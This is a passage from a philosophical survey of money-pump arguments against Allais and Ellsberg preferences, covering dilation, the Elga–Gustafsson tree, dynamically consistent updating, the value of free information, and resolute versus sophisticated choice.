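He also needed a different tree from Hammond's. The lock-in tree has the form of one that *Money-Pump Arguments* traces to Hammond and Steele, and it works only against someone who has a preference between A (here, a certain million) and B (a 10/11 chance of five million). The agent in the previous section had such a preference, but the Allais preferences do not include one. Someone indifferent between A and B would have no reason to abandon her plan at node 2, so the lock-in tree would not show that she had done anything wrong. The coin tree requires only that she prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble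 3.

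## The money pump against Ellsberg preferences, and ways of updating that avoid it

In the coin tree, we compare two plans by their odds, which suits Allais's gambles because their probabilities are known. But an agent with Ellsberg preferences thinks that some of her bets have no known odds, so an argument against her would be stronger if it didn't rely on odds. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (2026, forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*), Elga and Gustafsson give an argument with no probabilities in its premises. In their tree, the agent pays to avoid learning something that she could have learned for free.

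### News that lowers a bet's value either way

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and draws one ball from an urn of 100. The agent knows only that between 30 and 70 of the balls are green. Let H be the proposition that the coin lands heads, and U the proposition that the ball is green. The agent can bet on or against either proposition, and each bet pays $100 or nothing.

She values bets by maxmin and counts utility in dollars. Under each probability function in her set, or prior, the coin is fair and independent of the draw, and green has some probability q from 0.3 to 0.7. The heads bet and the tails bet are worth 50 each. The green bet is worth 30, because its worst case is an urn with 30 green balls, and the non-green bet is also worth 30, because its worst case is an urn with 70. So she prefers the heads bet to the green bet, and the tails bet to the non-green bet.

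Suppose that, before she sees either result, someone offers to tell her whether S is true, where S is the proposition that H and U have the same truth value. S is true if the results are heads and green, or tails and another colour. Whatever the urn contains, the probability of S is ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½.

If she hears that they match, the coin landed heads exactly if the ball is green. The chance of heads is then

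P(H given S) = ½q / ½ = q,

which could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, so the heads bet is now worth 30. If she hears that they do not match, the coin landed heads exactly if the ball is not green. The chance of heads is 1 − q, which again could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and the heads bet is again worth 30. She knows in advance that the news will bring the bet down from 50 to 30, whatever the news is.

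Statisticians call this widening "dilation". Before the news, every prior gives heads a probability of one half, and afterwards the priors disagree, whichever way the news turns out. This cannot happen to an agent with a single prior. If she thinks green has a chance of 0.6, her value for the heads bet rises to 60 after a match and falls to 40 after a mismatch, and the average is still 50. No single urn lowers the bet's value in both cases, but the maxmin agent values it at 30 each time because her worst case changes. It is an urn with 30 green balls after a match and an urn with 70 after a mismatch.

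Philosophers had already used dilation to argue against sets of priors. Elga and Gustafsson cite a 2009 paper by Roger White, who bases his argument on a proposition much like S. One of his objections is that the agent violates a version of the Reflection Principle, which says roughly that you should already hold the opinions you expect to hold later. A defender of sets of priors could answer that dilation is strange but harmless, so it matters whether dilation leaves the agent worse off.

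### From ambiguity sensitivity to a preference reversal

Elga and Gustafsson do not assume maxmin, or even that the agent's beliefs consist of probabilities. They call an agent ambiguity-sensitive if, for some H and U and some pair of prizes, she

1. prefers a bet on H to a bet on U, and
2. prefers a bet against H to a bet against U.

As with Ellsberg's bets, no single probability function fits both preferences, so the argument does not apply to someone who follows Buchak's theory. If H is the more ambiguous of the two propositions, the two preferences are those of someone who seeks ambiguity, so the argument applies to ambiguity seekers too.

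These preferences can look very sensible. In one of the paper's examples, a patient can choose a well-studied procedure that cures exactly half the time, or one of two untested procedures. She knows that exactly one of the untested procedures would cure her, but has no idea which. If she prefers the studied procedure to each of the untested ones, she is ambiguity-averse.

The argument depends most on Learning Elimination, the premise that once the agent learns that E is true, her preferences depend only on what her options yield where E is true. More exactly, suppose that X and X′ have the same outcomes wherever E is true, and that Y and Y′ do too. Then, after learning E, she ranks X at least as high as Y if and only if she ranks X′ at least as high as Y′. This applies only if E is not null, meaning that she does not treat it as negligible. For example, if you hold a lottery ticket and learn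 that the winning number is either 5 or 18, you need only look at what your ticket and another one pay on those two numbers to compare them.

Learning Elimination requires an agent to ignore states that she knows did not happen. The sure-thing principle, which someone with Ellsberg preferences already rejects, is similar, but it restricts her preferences before she learns anything and requires her to ignore states that might still happen. An agent who uses maxmin and updates every prior satisfies Learning Elimination, although maxmin violates the sure-thing principle.

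The proof compares the four bets. The first two columns of the table are the cases in which the results match.

| | Heads, green | Tails, not green | Heads, not green | Tails, green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads bet | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Green bet | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Tails bet | $0 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Non-green bet | $0 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

If the agent learns that the results match, the heads bet and the green bet pay the same in every remaining case, so by Learning Elimination she is indifferent between them. She is also indifferent between the tails bet and the non-green bet.

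If she learns that the results do not match, the heads bet pays the same as the non-green bet, and the green bet pays the same as the tails bet. So she only has to compare the heads bet with the tails bet. Since her preferences are complete, she ranks one at least as high as the other.

- Suppose she ranks the bet that pays on tails at least as high. Then she ranks the green bet at least as high as the heads bet after a mismatch, and also after a match. But at the moment she prefers the heads bet.
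- Suppose she ranks the bet that pays on heads at least as high. Then she ranks the non-green bet at least as high as the tails bet after a mismatch, and also after a match. But at the moment she prefers the tails bet.

In both cases she has what Elga and Gustafsson call an anticipated preference reversal. She prefers X to Y now, but knows that once she learns whether E is true, she will rank Y at least as high as X either way. The proof doesn't depend on coins or urns, since we can read the table with any H and U.

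(Transitivity enters only to show that neither S nor its negation is null. If the agent treated a match as negligible, the heads bet would be as good to her as the non-green bet, and the green bet as good as the tails bet. Preferring heads to green would then mean preferring non-green to tails, and she has the opposite preference. If she treated a mismatch as negligible, she would be indifferent between the heads bet and the green bet.)

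The proof also covers Ellsberg's own urn, with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow. Let H be "red" and U be "black". Bet 1 is then on H, bet 2 on U, bet 3 against U and bet 4 against H. A ball can't be both red and black, so H and U have the same truth value only if the ball is yellow. If a maxmin agent learns that it is yellow, bets 3 and 4 both pay $100. If she learns that it is not, red has a chance of at least one in three, while black might have no chance, so bet 3 is worth 33.3 and bet 4 is worth nothing. She prefers bet 4 to bet 3 now, but knows that she won't once she learns whether the ball is yellow.

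### The three-node tree

In the coin example, the heads bet and the green bet are both worth 30 after the news, so the reversal ends in a tie. A tie leaves her no worse off, so Elga and Gustafsson break it with a small penalty. Like the coin tree, this requires that her preferences stay the same when a small enough penalty is added.

Suppose, then, that she holds the heads bet less $1, which pays $99 on heads and costs her $1 on tails. She faces this tree:

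```
[1] -- pay $1 more --> heads bet less $2
 |
 +---- decline ------> news -- match -----> [2] -- switch --> green bet
                        |                    |
                        |                    +---- keep ----> heads bet less $1
                        |
                        +----- mismatch --> [3] -- switch --> green bet

|

+---- keep ----> heads bet less $1
```

At node 2 she knows that the green bet pays whenever the heads bet does, and switching saves her a dollar, so she switches. At node 3 the heads bet less $1 is worth 29 and the green bet is worth 30, so she switches there too. Before the news, her five plans have these values:

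| Plan | Value to her at node 1 |
|---|---|
| Pay | 48 |
| Decline, then keep the heads bet either way | 49 |
| Decline, then switch only after a match | 49.5 |
| Decline, then switch only after a mismatch | 29.5 |
| Decline, then switch either way | 30 |

A sophisticated agent sees that if she declines, she will switch whatever the news is, which makes declining worth 30. Paying leaves her with the heads bet less $2, which is worth 48, so she pays. But she could have kept the heads bet less $1 by turning down every offer. In this example she would pay nearly $19 to avoid hearing the news.

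The loss is easier to establish here than in the coin tree. She is a dollar worse off in every state, so the argument doesn't need the Weak Principle of Equiprobable Dominance or any other principle about odds.

The argument does have to assume that the agent predicts her own choices, but it assumes less than such arguments usually do. Ordinary backward induction assumes that she would choose rationally at every node, including those she could reach only by choosing irrationally. The game theorist Ken Binmore objected that someone who has just chosen irrationally may well do so again. Elga and Gustafsson assume only that she chooses rationally at the nodes she can reach without an irrational choice.

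Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose she declines at node 1. She chooses rationally there, so she can reach nodes 2 and 3 without an irrational choice, and would therefore choose rationally at both by switching to the green bet. She knows this at node 1, so declining amounts to choosing the green bet, which she ranks below paying. This contradicts the assumption that declining was rational, so she pays. The weaker assumption is enough because paying ends the tree, so the proof needs no assumption about what she would do after a mistake.

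A different tree exploits agents who do not look ahead. Suppose the agent holds the green bet plus $1 for certain, worth 31 to her. She can trade it for the heads bet less $1, worth 49, and after the news she can trade that for the plain green bet. A naive or myopic agent makes the first trade because the heads bet is worth more to her now. After the news it is no longer worth more, so she makes the second trade too. She ends up with the green bet but without the $1 she started with.

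In 1961 Ellsberg claimed that people with his preferences are not "throwing away utility", as they would be if they chose dominated strategies. Elga and Gustafsson present their tree as an answer to him. The tree does not lead people to a dominated strategy if they care about ambiguity only to break ties, since for them even a tiny penalty outweighs ambiguity. But Ellsberg did not have these people in mind, because his preferences should survive small changes to the urn. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, notes that the preferences seem just as appealing with 89 or 91 balls in the urn as with 90, so long as 30 are red, and that psychological experiments count against the tie-breaking account.

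### What earlier arguments had to assume

Elga had tried a more ambitious argument in 2010, and Bradley describes how it failed. An agent has no evidence about some proposition h, so her set of priors includes every probability from 0 to 1 for h. Someone offers her two bets in quick succession. Bet A loses 10 if h is true and wins 15 if it is false. Bet B wins 15 if h is true and loses 10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5. But a maxmin agent who considers each bet separately refuses both, because each has a worst expected value of −10, and so she gains nothing.

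Elga concluded that no decision rule for sets of priors was acceptable. But a sophisticated maxmin agent foresees that once she holds bet A she will want bet B as well, so she takes both and gets 5. Elga conceded this in an erratum. The 2026 tree avoids this problem, since a sophisticated agent loses money in it too.

Bradley also examines three newer rules, by Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud, that were meant to handle Elga's two bets. Each forbids sequences of choices that no single prior recommends, but Ellsberg's choices are such a sequence. If someone offers the agent bets 1 and 2, and then bets 3 and 4 on a fresh draw, no prior recommends bet 1 followed by bet 4, except one that is indifferent within both pairs. So these rules handle Elga's bets by ruling out the preferences that made sets of priors attractive.

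Earlier arguments that ambiguity aversion leads to losses relied on stronger assumptions. According to Elga and Gustafsson, Teddy Seidenfeld proved in 1988 that ambiguity-averse agents can choose sequences that they initially ranked below another available sequence. His proof assumes that the agents look ahead by unrestricted backward induction, rank acts whose outcomes are lotteries with given probabilities, and satisfy stochastic dominance. A critic could therefore blame one of these assumptions for the loss instead of ambiguity aversion.

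In 1993, Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton proved a result that doesn't rely on the given probabilities. They took a modified version of Savage's axioms, dropped the sure-thing principle, and added dynamic consistency, the requirement that the agent still wants to carry out her plan when the time comes. They showed that her beliefs must then take the form of an ordinary probability function. But they kept an axiom requiring that the size of the prize not affect which of two events she would rather bet on. Some theorists reject this axiom, and Elga and Gustafsson's agent may violate it.

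The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein used such results in a general attack on Ellsberg preferences. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), a draft of a paper they published the following year, they use fact-based updating, a condition close to Learning Elimination. They show that a naive agent with Ellsberg preferences can end up with a strictly dominated act, and that a sophisticated agent avoids this only by refusing free information. They compare the sophisticated agent to a statistician who chooses not to look at all the data, and think that both should be embarrassed. She can refuse at no charge in their tree, but Elga and Gustafsson add a fee for refusing, which she pays.

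All of these arguments concern agents with complete preferences. In some theories, such as Isaac Levi's and Truman Bewley's, an agent may leave some options unranked under ambiguity. Gustafsson has a separate argument against incomplete preferences.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply to Elga and Gustafsson. The best available answers are older and come from economists who already knew about the reversals. Marciano Siniscalchi sorts these answers in *Two out of three ain't bad*, his 2009 reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein. A theorist might want a theory to allow every attitude to ambiguity, to make later preferences depend only on what can still happen, and to make the agent dynamically consistent. A theory can do any two of these, but not all three.

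### Discarding priors to protect the plan

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff give up Learning Elimination to keep dynamic consistency. They start from the idea that updating a single prior by Bayes' rule is justified mainly because the agent then carries out her plans. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007), they ask which ways of updating a set of priors also ensure that she does.

Some ways of updating that avoid the money pump let the agent discard some of her priors when she gets the news. She applies Bayes' rule to the rest and uses maxmin as before. Which priors she discards depends on the plan she made and the options she had when she made it.

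In the three-node tree, her best plan is to decline, switch after a match, and keep the heads bet after a mismatch, which is worth 49.5. But at node 3 she no longer wants to keep the heads bet. If green has a chance of q, the heads bet less $1 has an expected value of 99 − 100q at that node, and the green bet has an expected value of 100q. Hanany and Klibanoff also let her randomise between options. If she tosses another coin to decide whether to switch, her expected value is 49.5, whatever q is. She will therefore keep the heads bet only if it is worth at least 49.5 after subtracting the $1, so she must discard every prior on which q is above 0.495. With the remaining priors, from 0.3 to 0.495, keeping is worth 49.5 and switching is worth 30, so she keeps the heads bet as planned. Since she can count on this at node 1, she declines to pay.

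This way of updating has a drawback. Suppose we instead give her the tails bet less $1 and let her switch to the non-green bet. The tree has the same shape, but her best plan is now to keep the tails bet after a mismatch. To make herself do that, she must discard every prior on which q is below 0.505. So after learning of a mismatch in the first tree, she acts as if fewer than half the balls were green, but after learning exactly the same thing in the second, she acts as if more than half were, and the two sets of priors she keeps have no member in common.

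Hanany and Klibanoff acknowledge this dependence and use a similar pair of trees to show that it is unavoidable. They think the alternatives are worse. Suppose an agent will learn whether the ball from Ellsberg's urn is yellow, and will bet on red or black if it is not. If she gets nothing on yellow, betting on red amounts to bet 1, so she plans to bet on red. If she gets $100 on yellow, betting on black amounts to bet 4, so she plans to bet on black. Yet once she knows that the ball is not yellow, the rest of the tree is the same in both cases. If her choice depended only on the rest of the tree, she would have to choose the same colour in both, and so abandon one of her plans. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff 2009) extends their approach to other models of ambiguity aversion, and *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff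 and Marom 2011) supplies algorithms for maxmin agents.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein find the behaviour hard to defend. They describe an agent who can pay to raise her payoff on yellow from nothing to $10 before she learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is not, she then bets on red or black to win $10. (The colours here follow Ellsberg's urn above; in their own urn, black is the colour with the known share.) If the improvement costs $3, her best plan is to buy it and then bet on black, which is worth 10 × ⅔ − 3, or about 3.67. If it costs $4, she does better not to buy it and to bet on red, which is worth about 3.33. Now suppose that the ball is not yellow. The improvement is then useless, and she faces the same two bets whether or not she bought it. But she bets on black if she spent the $3 and on red if she spent nothing. An economist would accuse her of letting a sunk cost affect her choice.

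Siniscalchi is not persuaded by the example. The cost only determines which part of the tree the agent enters, and the same pattern would appear if the improvement were free and we compared her choices with and without it. In his view, Hanany and Klibanoff set out to let choices depend on the rest of the tree, so pointing out this dependence is no objection.

He also makes a different objection that seems stronger. Take an urn in which 30 of 90 balls are red and at most 30 are black. If the ball is yellow, the agent gets nothing in one tree and $1 in another. If it is not yellow, she bets $1 on red or black in both trees. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, she can keep all her priors in the first tree when she learns that the ball is not yellow. In the second, if she planned to bet on black, she must discard every prior except the one on which the three colours are equally likely. (The plan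 to bet on black is only tied for best in this tree, but Siniscalchi shows how to adjust the numbers so that it is strictly best and she still discards nearly all of the ambiguity.) So after the same news about the same urn, she faces ambiguity in one tree and none in the other. Ellsberg described ambiguity as a matter of how much information one has and how reliable it is. It is hard to see how a payment she can no longer receive could change the amount or reliability of her information.

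Still, an agent who updates as Hanany and Klibanoff propose leaves the three-node tree without losing money. Elga and Gustafsson's argument shows that she is irrational only if rationality requires Learning Elimination, which they support with the lottery example. The example is persuasive for tickets compared after learning that the number is 5 or 18, but less clearly so for an agent who made a plan before the draw and thinks that the plan still matters.

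### Choosing the priors so that no reversal occurs

In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider kept maxmin and the rule of updating every prior, but restricted the set of priors. They required the set to be rectangular, a condition that depends on what the agent is going to learn. One can construct a new probability function by taking the probabilities of the possible pieces of news from one prior in the set, and the probabilities conditional on each piece of news from any prior in the set, possibly a different one for each piece. The set is rectangular if it contains every function constructed this way.

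The set in the coin example is not rectangular. All of its priors give a match a probability of one half. After a match, take the conditional probabilities from the prior with q = 0.3, so that heads has a chance of 0.3. After a mismatch, take them from the prior with q = 0.7, so that heads has a chance of 1 − 0.7, or 0.3 again. The combined function gives heads a probability of

½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.3.

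No prior in her set says that, because she knows the coin is fair.

If she adds all such combinations, her set becomes rectangular and the reversal disappears. But the probability of heads now ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and the heads bet is worth 30 from the start, the same as the green bet. She no longer prefers one to the other, so she has avoided the money pump by losing the Ellsberg preference. She also has to treat a coin she knows to be fair as if it might be biased, only because somebody may tell her whether it matches the ball.

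The other option is to keep the original set and say that the theory does not cover this tree. The theory still covers some kinds of news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein check the condition on the three-colour urn and find that a maxmin agent can learn whether the ball is red, the colour whose share is known, without any reversal. The condition fails if she learns whether the ball is yellow. The urn with no black balls gives "not yellow" a probability of 1/3, and the urn with no yellow balls gives red a probability of 1/3 given "not yellow". Multiplying the two gives red a probability of 1/9, although a third of the balls are red.

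They complain that learning that a ball is not yellow is not peculiar, and that a theory of rational choice should give guidance whatever information one has. The complaint is fair if the theory is meant as a defense of Ellsberg preferences in general. Rectangular sets do allow some ambiguity aversion, and Siniscalchi reports that this approach has been the most popular in applications, where the economist can decide in advance what people will learn. But Elga and Gustafsson choose what the agent learns to fit the preference. For any H and U that satisfy their two conditions, they suppose that the agent learns whether H and U match, and in that case the reversal is certain.

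### Paying the dollar and defending it

Siniscalchi keeps the full range of attitudes to ambiguity and lets later preferences depend only on what can still happen, but he gives up dynamic consistency. His agent follows consistent planning, which is another name for sophisticated choice.

In the three-node tree, that agent pays the dollar. Siniscalchi wrote long before Elga and Gustafsson, but his account of the tree in which Al-Najjar and Weinstein's agent refuses information applies equally to theirs. He denies that she dislikes information. If she declined to pay, she would get the information, but her later preferences would determine her decision. Paying settles the decision now. She is therefore choosing between information and commitment, and that choice doesn't show what she thinks of information alone. Similarly, preferring an even chance of $10 to a certain $2 doesn't show that someone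 is fond of risk.

The values in the table of plans support his point. If the agent could commit to any plan, she would want to hear the news, because switching after a match would save her the dollar half the time and raise the value from 49 to 49.5. If she can't commit, the news would leave her with a plan worth 30, so she gives up one dollar to avoid a drop of 19. Siniscalchi adds that information can instead be worth having on balance, and describes trees in which it keeps some of its value even though the agent can't commit.

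Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated the appeal to commitment. They accept it for a smoker who throws away his cigarettes, since he cannot argue himself out of an addiction. But the agent adopted her way of handling uncertainty to help her think, and if it leads her to pay to avoid information, she can adopt another. Siniscalchi answers that theorists should study the preferences people still have after thinking them over, so the agent has already had the chance to change hers. If they remain inconsistent over time, he says, calling them embarrassing only expresses the critic's taste.

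That answer works less well against Elga and Gustafsson than against Al-Najjar and Weinstein. Siniscalchi holds that rational preferences must not lead to strictly dominated choices, and he rejects naive choice for that reason. But his sophisticated agent takes the heads bet less $2, which is strictly dominated by the heads bet less $1. To defend her, he would have to object that she could never have kept what she gave up, an objection that Gustafsson's rearranged coin tree also faced. Elga and Gustafsson count the heads bet less $1 as on offer because she would have got it by turning down every trade, and nobody but herself would have stopped her from doing so.

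## Looking ahead and keeping to a plan

Siniscalchi's agent pays a dollar because she foresees what she would otherwise choose. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent pays nothing, but she has to follow her earlier plan when she makes a later choice. Someone with Allais preferences can use either defence, and both are easier to judge in her case because she knows all the probabilities.

### What foresight can prevent

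Foresight became a standard reply to money pumps because it defeats the simplest one. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a dean and a job candidate in 1955. The candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. She starts with the full professorship. The dean charges her $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 more to move to the associate post, and another $20 to return to the full professorship. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less.

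If she knows that all three offers are coming, she can work backwards. She would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave her with the full professorship at a further cost. When the second offer comes, she holds the assistant post, which she prefers to the full professorship, so she refuses and has paid $20 only once, for a job she did not already have.

But the dean can reorder his offers. He first asks for $20 to let her keep the full professorship. If she refuses, he offers the associate post, and if she refuses that too, the assistant post. She would accept the last offer, so refusing the associate post would leave her with the assistant post. She prefers associate to assistant, so she would accept the second offer. Refusing to pay at the start would therefore leave her with the associate post. She prefers the full professorship less $20, so she pays. *Risk*, a chapter of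 lecture notes on decision theory, repairs the simple money pump in the same way.

The lock-in tree and the three-node tree also put the payment first. In trees of this kind, foresight is the reason she pays.

### Paying to choose before the draw

The agent in the lock-in tree plans to take the safe million (1 against 0.9901), but would take the lottery if she reached the later node (about 1.65 against 1). She would pay more than the small fee in that tree to avoid having the choice. If her utility rises evenly from $0 to $1M, the difference between 1 and 0.9901 is worth $9,900, so she would pay up to that amount.

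Allais's figure of 11% is close to the worst case for her. With these utilities and r(p) = p², the fee she would pay is highest when her chance of reaching the later node is about 11%. Her plan and her later choice conflict only if that chance is below about 22%. Above that, she plans from the start to take the lottery, so she has no reason to pay a fee.

Gustafsson gives the general form of this tree in a footnote (Case 2*). The agent prefers one option to another when each stands alone, but reverses that preference when each is mixed with the same third option. Here she prefers the lottery when each stands alone, but the safe million when each is mixed with an 89% chance of a million. A sophisticated chooser with such preferences accepts a slightly worse version of the mixture she prefers, because otherwise she would later choose the option she prefers alone. If the same draw settles the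 outcome whether or not she accepts, she is worse off in every state than if she had refused the fee and then taken the safe million.

His main text uses a smaller tree, Case 2, which has no initial choice and no fee. The draw comes first, and she chooses only if the 89% event does not occur. If she would then take the lottery, her plan before the draw is worth 0.9901 when one worth 1 is available. If she would take the safe million, she turns down an option worth 1.65 for one worth 1. Either way she violates the Principle of Prospect Guidance. A sophisticated chooser violates it before the draw and a resolute chooser after it, so the two defences must reject the principle at different points in the tree.

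### Good's theorem

The $9,900 is also what the agent would pay to avoid information. Suppose she must choose between gambles 1 and 2, and someone offers to tell her first whether the winning ticket is among tickets 12 to 100, which pay $1M under both gambles. Without this information she picks gamble 1, but if she learns that the winning ticket is not among them, she will pick gamble 2, so she would rather choose before finding out.

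An expected utility maximiser never has a reason to do this. The statistician I. J. Good proved it in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Let the possible pieces of news be E1, …, En, exactly one of which is true. The expected utility of any act a is the average of its expected utilities after each piece of news:

EU(a) = P(E1)·EU(a given E1) + … + P(En)·EU(a given En).

Let a* be the act she would choose without the news. If she hears the news first, she can still choose a* whatever the news is, and she will switch to another act only if it is at least as good given the news. So each term in the sum for a* stays the same or goes up, and the total cannot fall. The total rises if some piece of news with positive probability makes another act strictly better. The proof assumes that the news costs nothing, that hearing it doesn't change the outcomes, and that she will update by Bayes'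 rule and then choose the best act.

For example, take an expected utility maximiser with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1M and $5M. Without news she chooses gamble 2, which is worth 1.09. If she can first learn whether ticket 1 has won, she chooses gamble 1 in that case and gamble 2 otherwise, which is worth

0.01 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.89 × 1 = 1.10.

The risk-weighted agent would welcome this news too, so she doesn't dislike information in general. Without it, she takes gamble 1, which is worth 1. With it, she has a 90% chance of $1M and a 10% chance of $5M, which is worth 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 1.01.

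The news about tickets 12 to 100 is different because the first step of Good's proof fails for her. After that news, gamble 2 will be worth 1 with probability 89% and about 1.65 with probability 11%. The average is 1.07, but she values gamble 2 at 0.9901 before the news. Gamble 1 is worth 1 both before and after the news. So she ranks gamble 1 first, though she would rank gamble 2 first if she averaged her later values.

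Peter Wakker, in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (1988), proved that any violation of independence, not just one with Allais's numbers, leads to some situation in which the agent would rather not have free information. We can look for such a situation by following Case 2*. The agent has to choose between the two mixtures, and we offer to tell her before she chooses whether chance has picked the shared part.

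This result concerns agents who choose at each node as if the rest of the tree had never existed. News cannot make a resolute chooser worse off, because she can plan to ignore it. Accepting the news therefore only adds to the plans available to her, which cannot make her best one worse. She gets the benefit of Good's theorem even if she does not maximise expected utility.

### Whether refusing free information is irrational

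Buchak accepts that her theory has this consequence. In *Instrumental Rationality, Epistemic Rationality, and Evidence-Gathering* (2010), she argues that a risk-averse agent can have good reason to decline free evidence, because evidence can mislead. In Allais's case, if the agent hears that tickets 12 to 100 have lost, she takes gamble 2, and if ticket 1 has won, she gets nothing instead of $1M. Beforehand, there is a 1% chance of this and a 10% chance that the news gets her $5M instead of $1M, and for her the possible gain does not make up for the risk.

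This reasonably describes her attitude before the news, but her attitude will change afterwards. Once tickets 12 to 100 are ruled out, the chance of ending up with nothing rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 11, and she now thinks the risk is worth taking. So she pays to prevent a choice that she would fully endorse at the time. Unlike a smoker who throws away his cigarettes because he expects to regret smoking them, she doesn't expect to regret the choice she is preventing.

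Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow argue in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2020) that if Buchak's kind of risk avoidance is rational, then avoiding evidence can be commendable even when we judge it by the accuracy of the agent's beliefs. So, they argue, a follower of Buchak cannot easily excuse refusing evidence in someone who wants money while faulting it in someone who wants the truth. A reader can take this as a reason to tolerate avoiding evidence or to doubt the theory.

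Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele face a similar conflict in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016). Their agents have sets of priors, like the agent in the previous section who paid to avoid hearing whether the coin matched the ball. Bradley and Steele find it compelling that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, but also that rational agents may have imprecise beliefs. As a compromise, they favour decision theories that only permit an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that oblige her to. This compromise isn't available to the sophisticated agent in the lock-in tree, whose theory requires her to pay because she strictly prefers $1 million minus $5,000 to what she would get by waiting.

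One might also object that a sophisticated chooser is hardly one agent, since she treats her later self as an opponent to outmanoeuvre. Theorists usually interpret consistent planning as the solution to a game among a person's successive selves, but Siniscalchi (2010) shows in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* that it also follows from assumptions about how a single individual ranks whole decision trees. On this reading, she ranks the small tree, in which she has a million less the fee, above the larger tree that contains the later choice. Her behaviour is then coherent in one sense, but she still pays a fee that a different way of choosing would have saved.

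The complaints about ignorance and about the fee concern the same decision tree, so a critic should not count them as two separate losses. The complaint about ignorance may still persuade people whom the complaint about the fee does not. Someone can dismiss a fee in an invented series of offers, but choosing before or after learning the facts is common.

### Resolute choice and risks already borne

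Edward McClennen developed resolute choice at length in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). It spares the agent the fee in the lock-in tree.

She also avoids the dominated plan in the coin tree. Before the toss, her best plan was gamble 1 on heads and gamble 3 on tails. If the coin lands tails, she faces Allais's second pair and takes gamble 3 as planned, although she would take gamble 4 if someone offered her the pair on its own. She therefore avoids the dominated plan by not acting on one of the two preferences under attack, and her choices within this tree do not follow the Allais pattern. How often she could act on both preferences would then depend on how many of her choices belong to one tree, and it isn't obvious where a tree begins. A resolute person who had planned for both pairs since childhood might never choose both gamble 1 and gamble 4.

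McClennen's agent needs a reason to care, at the later node, about a branch that chance has already ruled out. Machina (1989) gives one in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. When an agent has run a risk that came to nothing, the risk is gone in the sense that she has consumed it. But it may still be relevant to what she should do next, just as what you want for dessert can depend on the main course you have already eaten.

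An agent who reasons this way values each option at the later node as part of the whole gamble, including the 89% branch that failed:

| What the failed branch would have paid | Safe million | 10/11 chance of $5M |
|---|---|---|
| $1M | 1 (gamble 1) | 0.9901 (gamble 2) |
| Nothing | 0.0121 (gamble 3) | 0.02 (gamble 4) |

She takes the safe million if the branch she just missed paid a million, and the lottery if it paid nothing. She follows her plan in both cases, so nobody can sell her protection against abandoning it. But her options at the node are the same in both cases.

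Machina's best-known example makes this look natural. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but prefers tossing a coin to either. No utilities fit these preferences, because if giving Abigail the treat has utility a and giving it to Benjamin has utility b, the coin toss has an expected utility of (a + b)/2, which cannot be greater than both. Yet *Risk*, which discusses a variant in which she slightly favours one child, calls it absurd to claim that rational agents cannot value fairness.

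Suppose the coin lands heads, so Abigail wins. If the mother considered only what could still happen, she would be in the same position as before the toss, with a treat, two children and a coin, and would prefer to toss again. After the second toss she would want a third. She should give the treat to Abigail, and the reason seems to be that Benjamin has had his chance. So a sensible person takes account of a branch that can no longer happen.

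*Money-Pump Arguments* offers another explanation, which James Joyce had also given. The mother cares about distributing the treat fairly, so Abigail getting it after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her. This difference remains after the coin has landed. When the mother hands over the treat, she is choosing the fair outcome from those still available, and she doesn't need to weigh outcomes that are no longer possible.

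This explanation seems right for the mother, and it weakens the example as a defence of the Allais preferences. Benjamin's lost chance matters because he had a claim to a chance. The lock-in tree involves only one person, and her earlier 89% chance of a million did not satisfy anyone's claim. To use Machina's reasoning, she has to hold that the missed branch matters even though it doesn't make the safe million any fairer.

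### Acting against a preference or changing it

Gustafsson's main objection to resolute choice is a dilemma about whether the resolute agent still prefers the lottery when she reaches the later node.

She might still prefer the lottery but take the safe million because that was the plan. Gustafsson finds this version in the philosopher David Gauthier's work and in Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*. He objects that her preference is supposed to reflect everything she cares about, so if she prefers the lottery all things considered, nothing else could give her a reason to refuse it.

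Gauthier answers that the agent should compare keeping to the plan with what she would have had if she had never adopted it. Without the plan she would have locked in a million less the fee, which is worse than the full million she gets by keeping to it. Gustafsson, following Michael Bratman, replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer a reason to follow it. At the later node she can't lock in the million less the fee, and her alternative to keeping to the plan is the lottery, which she values at 1.65.

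Suppose instead that adopting the plan changed her preference, so that she now wants the safe million. This is how Gustafsson reads McClennen's book. She avoids the fee, but only by giving up a preference that the argument was meant to criticise, so Gustafsson counts this as a success for money-pump arguments.

He also argues that if she can change her preferences by adopting a plan, then waiting with changed preferences and waiting with unchanged ones are different options at the first node, and the original tree contains only the second. If we add the first and make it cost more than the fee for locking in, she will pay the fee. He gives the same reply to the suggestion that adopting a plan leaves her unable to depart from it. Odysseus could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied, but if a tree contains only the untied voyage, he cannot choose to be tied.

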